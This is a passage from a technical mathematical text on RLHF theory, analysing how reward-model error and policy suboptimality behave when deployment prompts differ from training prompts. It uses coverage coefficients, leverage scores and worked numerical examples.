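$$\mathbb{E}_{x\sim d'}\,\mathrm{gap}(x)\;\le\;4\eta\beta^2\;\mathbb{E}_{x\sim d',\,a\sim\pi^*}\big[D^2(x,a)\big].$$

The average on the right is at most $W D^{*2}$, and can be much less. If the rewards of coding answers depend on the same features as the rewards of other answers, $D^2(x,a)$ may be no higher for coding, in which case the shift does not increase the average.

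Statisticians call this kind of change covariate shift. Amortila, Cao and Krishnamurthy (2024), in *Mitigating Covariate Shift in Misspecified Regression with Applications to Reinforcement Learning*, show that when the class contains the true function, the squared error of least squares after the shift is at most of order $\log N/n$ times the largest ratio of test to training probability. They cite earlier proofs that no method can remove this factor in general. In fine-tuning, the input is a prompt together with a response, so the ratio is

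$$\frac{d'(x)}{d(x)}\cdot\frac{\pi(a|x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a|x)},$$

and the factors for prompts and responses multiply.

Tang and colleagues separate the two factors in the same way. They bound the error in a policy's average reward when the reward model is trained on prompts from one distribution and the policy is deployed on another. The bound is the root-mean-square error on the training data times a prompt factor and a response factor. The prompt factor is the root mean square of $d'(x)/d(x)$ over the training prompts, which is 2.9 in the coding example. The response factor is the root mean square of $\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}}$ over the training responses, taken at the prompt where this is largest, and is 6.0 for $\pi^*$ in the worked example. With these values, a reward error of 0.01 on the training data can become an error of 0.17 in average reward.

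The prompt factor of 2.9 is smaller than $\sqrt{W}\approx4.5$ because it averages over prompts instead of taking the worst one. But as with an averaged response ratio, the bound is proportional to the reward error rather than its square, so it gives only the $1/\varepsilon^2$ rate.

Both factors are finite only if $d$ can produce every prompt that $d'$ can. If one user prompt in a million is in a language that $d$ never produces, both $W$ and the prompt factor of Tang and colleagues are infinite.

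### Prompts the training distribution never produces

For tabular rewards, $D^2(x,a) = 1/(d(x)\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(a|x))$ is infinite at any prompt with $d(x)=0$. Two candidate rewards can agree on all possible training data and disagree completely at such a prompt. The tabular KL-PCB of Ji and colleagues treats all unlabeled prompt-response pairs alike, so it outputs the reference policy there.

In the worked example, the reference policy loses 0.17 at $\eta=5$ and 0.53 at $\eta=10$. In general, with rewards in $[0,1]$, it loses most when answers are either right or wrong and it is right with probability $\frac1\eta-\frac{1}{e^\eta-1}$. At $\eta=5$, that probability is 19% and the largest possible loss is 0.48.

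A learner without a margin has no such protection, because its estimate at the new prompt depends on which of the equally well-fitting candidates it happens to pick. Suppose the estimate is 1 for a wrong answer with reference probability 0.01, and 0 for every other answer. At $\eta=5$, the learned policy gives that wrong answer 60% of the time and loses 0.60.

If the reward class does connect the new prompt to the training data, much more is possible. The quadratic bound comes from an argument about one prompt at a time, so it holds at any $x$, whether or not $d$ can produce it. For some intermediate policy $\pi_s$, where $s$ may now depend on the prompt,

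$$\mathrm{gap}(x)\;\le\;\eta\,\mathbb{E}_{a\sim\pi_s}\big[\Delta(x,a)^2\big]\;\le\;\eta\,D^2\;\mathbb{E}_{x'\sim d,\,a'\sim\pi_{\text{ref}}}\big[\Delta(x',a')^2\big].$$

The second step applies the definition of $D^2$ to each response. The average on the right is the squared error on the training distribution, which is of order $\log N/n$. So order $\eta D^2\log N/\varepsilon$ labels on the reference policy's responses bring the gap below $\varepsilon$ at every prompt at once. The coefficient $D^2$ gave the same count for the average over $d$, so the guarantee for unseen prompts needs no extra labels. With pessimism, the gap at a prompt is at most $4\eta\beta^2$ times the average of $D^2(x,a)$ over $\pi^*$'s responses to that prompt, so the prompt's bad responses need no coverage.

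The two-batch method of Zhao, Ye and colleagues provides only part of this guarantee. Its second batch reduces the reward error below $1/\eta$ only on average over $d$, so the bound on the gap at an arbitrary prompt is still $\eta\times(1/\eta)^2 = 1/\eta$. In the earlier example at $\eta=5$, its 3,000 labels guarantee a gap of at most 0.2 at a prompt outside $d$, while 50,000 labels on the reference policy's responses guarantee at most 0.01 there too.

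### A linear example

An example with two features shows how $D^2$ can be finite at a prompt with $d(x)=0$. The first is $+1$ for a correct factual answer, $-1$ for a wrong one, and 0 for code. The second is $+1$ for code that passes its tests, $-1$ for code that fails them, and 0 for everything else. The reward is 0.5 plus a weighted sum of the two features, and the learner has to find the weights.

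Suppose 2% of the labelled responses are code and the rest are factual answers, so the feature covariance is diagonal with entries 0.98 and 0.02. The coefficient $D^2(x,a)$ is then the leverage score, which is $1/0.98\approx1.02$ for a factual answer and $1/0.02=50$ for code. If the average squared error on the training data is 0.0001 and $\eta=5$, the gap is at most about 0.0005 at any factual prompt and 0.025 at any coding prompt, including prompts that no rater has seen.

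If none of the labelled responses is code, the second entry is 0 and the leverage of code is infinite. Changing the second weight then does not affect any training response, so the labels cannot determine it. The positive constant $\lambda$ mentioned earlier would cap the leverage at $n/\lambda$. But KL-PCB's squared margin is the leverage times a factor proportional to $1/n$, so the margin does not shrink however many labels the learner collects.

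Suppose a user asks a factual question in Finnish, and the training data contain no Finnish. If the first feature records correctness in any language, the leverage of a Finnish answer is 1.02 and the gap is at most 0.0005. If the reward class has a separate weight for correctness in Finnish, the leverage is infinite. The two cases have the same data and reference policy and differ only in the reward class.

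The developer can also choose the prompts. Doubling the share of code from 2% to 4% halves its leverage, which helps coding prompts as much as doubling the whole dataset. With an equal split, both leverage scores are 2, which is the lowest the larger score can be with two features.

### The policy also has to generalize

The bound for each prompt assumes that the deployed policy at the new prompt is exactly proportional to $\pi_{\text{ref}}\,e^{\eta\hat R}$. A neural network trained on prompts from $d$ need not match this formula on other prompts, since the training objective does not include them. Rejection sampling avoids the problem but requires many draws for each answer.

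Li, Yi and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Theoretical Understanding to the Generalization of RLHF*, study the generalization of the policy separately. They assume that the learner knows the reward and has only a finite set of training prompts. The reward is linear in $k$ features, and every policy in the class has the form $\pi_\theta\propto\pi_{\text{ref}}\,e^{\eta\,\theta\cdot\phi}$, so one weight vector determines the behaviour at all prompts. If $\theta^*$ is the true weight vector, the gradient of the gap at prompt $x$ is

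$$\nabla_\theta\,\mathrm{gap}(x)=\eta\,V_x(\theta)\,(\theta-\theta^*),$$

where $V_x(\theta)$ is the covariance of the features over $\pi_\theta$'s responses to that prompt. Training stops when the average gradient over the training prompts is zero. If the features of the responses vary in every direction across those prompts, the average of $V_x$ is invertible and training can stop only at $\theta^*$. The learned policy is then optimal at every prompt, including those outside $d$.

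Li and colleagues prove that this happens with high probability once there are enough prompts. For ten features, with feature vectors and true weights of length at most 1, their theorem requires at least 1.5 million prompts at 95% confidence. In principle, a single prompt can be enough if its responses vary in every direction, so the theorem's constants must be very loose.

They consider this condition unrealistic because a limited variety of prompts usually leaves some directions uncovered, in which case no method can recover the true weights. They instead assume only that the part of any feature vector outside the covered directions shrinks as prompts accumulate. Under this weaker assumption, the suboptimality averaged over $d$ is of order $1/\sqrt n$ for $n$ prompts. Training by stochastic gradient steps adds a term of order $T^{-1/8}$ after $T$ steps, so halving that term takes 256 times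 as many steps.

### Covering responses and covering prompts

Good coverage of responses does not imply good coverage of prompts. Suppose every prompt has two possible answers and the reference policy gives each half the time, so that $C_{\text{all}}=2$. All the training prompts are about arithmetic, but a user asks about law. The ratio of any policy's probabilities to the reference policy's is still at most 2 on the legal question, but the training labels give no information about that question unless the reward class connects law to arithmetic. If one legal answer has reward 1 and the other 0, the reference policy's KL-regularized objective on that question is 0.36 below the optimum at $\eta=5$.

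$W$ can also be small when the training data probably contain no correct answer to a given question. Suppose users ask only ten different questions, and the training data contain 10,000 labels for each. Then $W$ cannot exceed 10, however often users ask each question. But if the reference policy gives the right answer once in a million attempts, there is a 99% chance that a given question has no correct answer among its labels. At $\eta=20$, the optimal policy would be right nearly every time, and a learner who stays with the reference policy loses 0.31.

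When rewards share structure across prompts, a developer can repair some gaps in response coverage by choosing different prompts. For instance, a reference policy might rarely include a test when asked to fix a bug but often include one when asked to write a new function. If the reward has a single feature for including a test, labels on the new-function prompts also determine the value of a test in bug fixes.

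The known remedies for poor response coverage do not help with poor prompt coverage. The chi-squared penalty removes the response ratio from the bound, but Zhao, Ji and colleagues still average the error over $d$, so a change in the mix of prompts multiplies their bound by $W$. Online methods collect labels on new responses, but in the analyses of the two-batch method and KL-UCB, the prompts still come from $d$. The coverage profile also averages over $d$. A budget on the average KL divergence does not restrict the policy on prompts outside $d$, because those prompts add nothing to the average.

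### When the reward class is wrong about new prompts

All of these guarantees assume realizability. If the true reward is not one of the candidates, a change in the mix of prompts can amplify the error even with unlimited labels.

Suppose again that 2% of the training prompts are coding questions. Every prompt has two answers of equal reward, 0.5, and the reference policy gives each half the time. The class has only two candidates. The first overrates one answer and underrates the other by 0.05 at every prompt. The second is correct except on coding questions, where it overrates and underrates the same answers by 0.35. The average squared error on the training distribution is 0.0025 for the first candidate and 0.00245 for the second, so with enough data least squares picks the second.

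| Candidate | Gap on coding questions, $\eta=5$ | Average gap with 2% coding | Average gap with 40% coding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Off by 0.05 everywhere | 0.006 | 0.006 | 0.006 |
| Off by 0.35 on coding only | 0.112 | 0.002 | 0.045 |

The second candidate really is better for the training mix, but it is seven times worse for the users' mix. Amortila and colleagues call this misspecification amplification. They show that if the best candidate is within $\zeta$ of the truth everywhere, the squared error of least squares after a shift can come arbitrarily close to $W\zeta^2$, even though the best candidate's squared error is at most $\zeta^2$.

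Their remedy, disagreement-based regression, compares two candidates only on inputs where their predictions differ by at least a threshold, which must be $3\zeta$ or more. With a threshold of 0.15, the two candidates above differ by enough only on coding questions, where the first does better. The method chooses the candidate whose worst result against any other candidate is best. As labels accumulate, its squared error after the shift falls to order $\zeta^2$, without the factor $W$. The method still requires $W$ to be finite, so it cannot help with prompts that $d$ never produces.

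A finite $D^2$ does not prevent amplification either. With unlimited data, the root-mean-square distance between the least-squares choice and the best candidate is at most $2\zeta$ on the training distribution, because both are within $\zeta$ of the truth there. At a single new response, the estimate can therefore be wrong by up to $(2D+1)\zeta$. With $D^2=50$ and $\zeta=0.05$, that is 0.76 for rewards between 0 and 1. Amortila and colleagues note that in multi-step problems, earlier lower bounds imply that amplification is unavoidable under coverage measures that compare errors, as $D^2$ does, instead of probabilities.

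Online learning escapes amplification as long as the prompts keep coming from $d$, because the labels are on the learner's own responses. *Online KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning with Function Approximation under Misspecification* analyses a version of KL-UCB that adds $\zeta$ to every bonus. Its regret after $T$ rounds is at most of order

$$\eta\,\big[d_E\log(NT/\delta)+T\zeta^2\big].$$

Divided by the number of rounds, the second term is the floor of order $\eta\zeta^2$ derived earlier, and it has no coverage coefficient. Setting the bonus requires the value of $\zeta$. If that value is unknown, the paper suggests running several copies of the learner with different guesses. $\zeta$ also has to account for the best candidate's error on prompts that $d$ never produces.

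Misspecification is hardest to notice on prompts that are not in the training data. Suppose the only feature is length, which is 1 for a long response and 0 for a short one, and the reward is modelled as length times an unknown weight between 0 and 1. The training prompts all ask for essays, for which long responses have reward 1 and short ones have reward 0. Half of the labelled responses are long, so $D^2=2$, and the learner soon finds that the weight is 1.

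A user then asks a yes-or-no question, for which the short response has reward 1 and the long one 0. At $\eta=5$, with a reference policy that is equally likely to give either, the learned policy gives the long response 99.3% of the time. Its suboptimality gap is 0.99, compared with 0.36 for the reference policy. The per-prompt bound on the gap is almost zero, because the average squared error on the training data is almost zero and $D^2$ is only 2. An evaluation on new essay prompts, however large, would not reveal the mistake. To find it, the developer has to collect labels on yes-or-no questions.
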